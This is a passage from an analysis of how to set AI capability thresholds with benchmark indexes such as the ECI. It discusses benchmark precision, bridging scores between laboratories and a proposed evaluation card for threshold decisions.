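A rule could cover every model with an expected score of at least 62% on this benchmark under stated test conditions. If Epoch AI changed its anchors, the capability, difficulty and slope values would change together, so the expected score would stay at 62%. Experts could also judge from the tasks whether a model that completes 62% of them is dangerous, which nobody can do with a composite score of 170.

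The benchmark used to define a limit has to be precise near that limit. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model to show how precisely one result locates an AI model on the ECI scale. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95% corresponds to 176 ± 4. The same test could therefore define a limit near 162 much more precisely than one near 176. A drafter can use several benchmarks of suitable difficulty, which also makes the rule less vulnerable to one contaminated test.

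### A bridge between laboratories

PIRLS had a problem similar to the laboratories' in 2021, when about half of the countries switched from paper to computers, a change that could itself make the test easier or harder. In 16 populations, Bezirhan and colleagues also had a paper sample, often from the same schools as the computer sample but from different classrooms. Because the two groups were equivalent, the researchers could align their score distributions without assuming that any question was equally hard in both versions.

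Laboratories could build such a bridge more easily. A student remembers the paper test, but an AI model can take both versions from the same starting point, so laboratories don't need equivalent groups. Companies would run an agreed set of models on their own internal benchmarks. They would also run their own models on a shared set of benchmarks with the same settings. Suppose individual models' scores differ by 2 points between two companies' indexes after conversion. With four bridge models, the companies could estimate the average offset between the indexes to within about 1 point, and with sixteen, to within about half a point.

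Open-weight models suit this role well because a company can run them on its own computers without exposing its secret test questions to a competitor. They could also help with pretraining loss. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are in different units, but each company could measure the same model on its own test text.

But the models used to convert between scales have to include some that score as high as the limit. A conversion between the AECI and the ECI based on models up to o3 is five points off for Claude Fable 5. Open-weight models have lagged the frontier by about eight ECI points, so companies would also have to include recent closed models, perhaps with an outside evaluator running the tests.

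### What a report would contain

Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify the modeling decisions behind a result. They point out that a model's score also varies with question wording, settings and context, and that most benchmarks word each question only one way. The usual error bars leave out this variation. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* calls for publishing results for individual questions, because a benchmark's overall score doesn't show whether its questions separate strong models from weak ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, mentions a checklist for evaluation designers.

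A similar card for a threshold decision could be short. This one is for the hypothetical model at 168.

| Entry | Content | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 = 130; GPT-5, August 2025, medium reasoning = 150 | Rebuilding the scale from the wrong model |
| Fit | Data, code and benchmark list archived before testing | Scores that move after the decision |
| Score | 168, standard error 2 | Treating an estimate as exact |
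| Link error | 1.5, from rescoring old models | Comparing a new score with an old limit as if nothing had changed |
| Chance of being above 170 | 21%, with a trigger at 20% | A margin chosen after the fact |
| Planned alternatives | 7 of 12 exceed the trigger | Reporting only the convenient method |
| Bridge | Results for eight shared models | Limits that mean different things at different companies |

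Current practice covers some of these entries. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a slope ratio for each of three break dates. Without those ratios, few readers would have known how much the choice of date mattered. But Anthropic's policy did not specify which break would count, and most of the benchmarks in the AECI remain unpublished. Epoch AI publishes its scores, intervals and method but not the anchor versions, which would be easy to add.

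School testing also has an independent check that AI indexes mostly lack. A technical group reviewed the PISA 2025 data before publication and recommended how to handle quality problems. OECD's *Reader's guide* describes the remaining limitations and says that new evidence may require further adjustments. METR's work inside Anthropic is the closest counterpart for a company's internal index.

### Gaming, secrecy and false alarms

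Freezing the list of benchmarks gives developers time to train for them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that such training can make a model look more capable than it is. With a level threshold, this error is cautious because it triggers safeguards too early. An inflated score for a reference model is more dangerous because it lets more capable successors qualify for an exemption. Linking benchmarks need particular care because developers supplied 40% of their scores in Zhu's data, compared with 19% for other benchmarks. Index makers can limit the problem by keeping some questions secret, and by using each frozen fit only for a set period before replacing a minority of the benchmarks.

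A company that keeps its internal benchmarks confidential can still publish the bridge models' scores and prove, without revealing its plan, that the plan did not change. Before testing, the company publishes a hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character of it. An evaluator who later sees the file can check that it matches the hash. Zhu's analysis files already record hashes of their inputs. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would allow this check. The public would still have to trust the evaluators about whatever the company redacts.

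The main drawback of guard bands is false alarms, which no convention removes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept a similar drawback. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Whether this preference suits a capability threshold depends on what the trigger leads to. If it halts a release, stopping a model at 167 more than a third of the time is a serious problem. If it first leads to two weeks of further tests on a frozen fit, a false alarm does little harm, and the tests may settle the question.

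None of these conventions makes an irrelevant benchmark relevant. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* notes that a score used to certify a system as safe becomes a claim about a hidden property of the system, beyond the questions it answered. That claim needs its own evidence. If a limit of 170 is meant to prevent biological attacks, researchers would have to show that models above it give novices more help in a laboratory than models below it. Without that evidence, a 21% chance of being above 170 does not measure the danger, even if it is calculated correctly.
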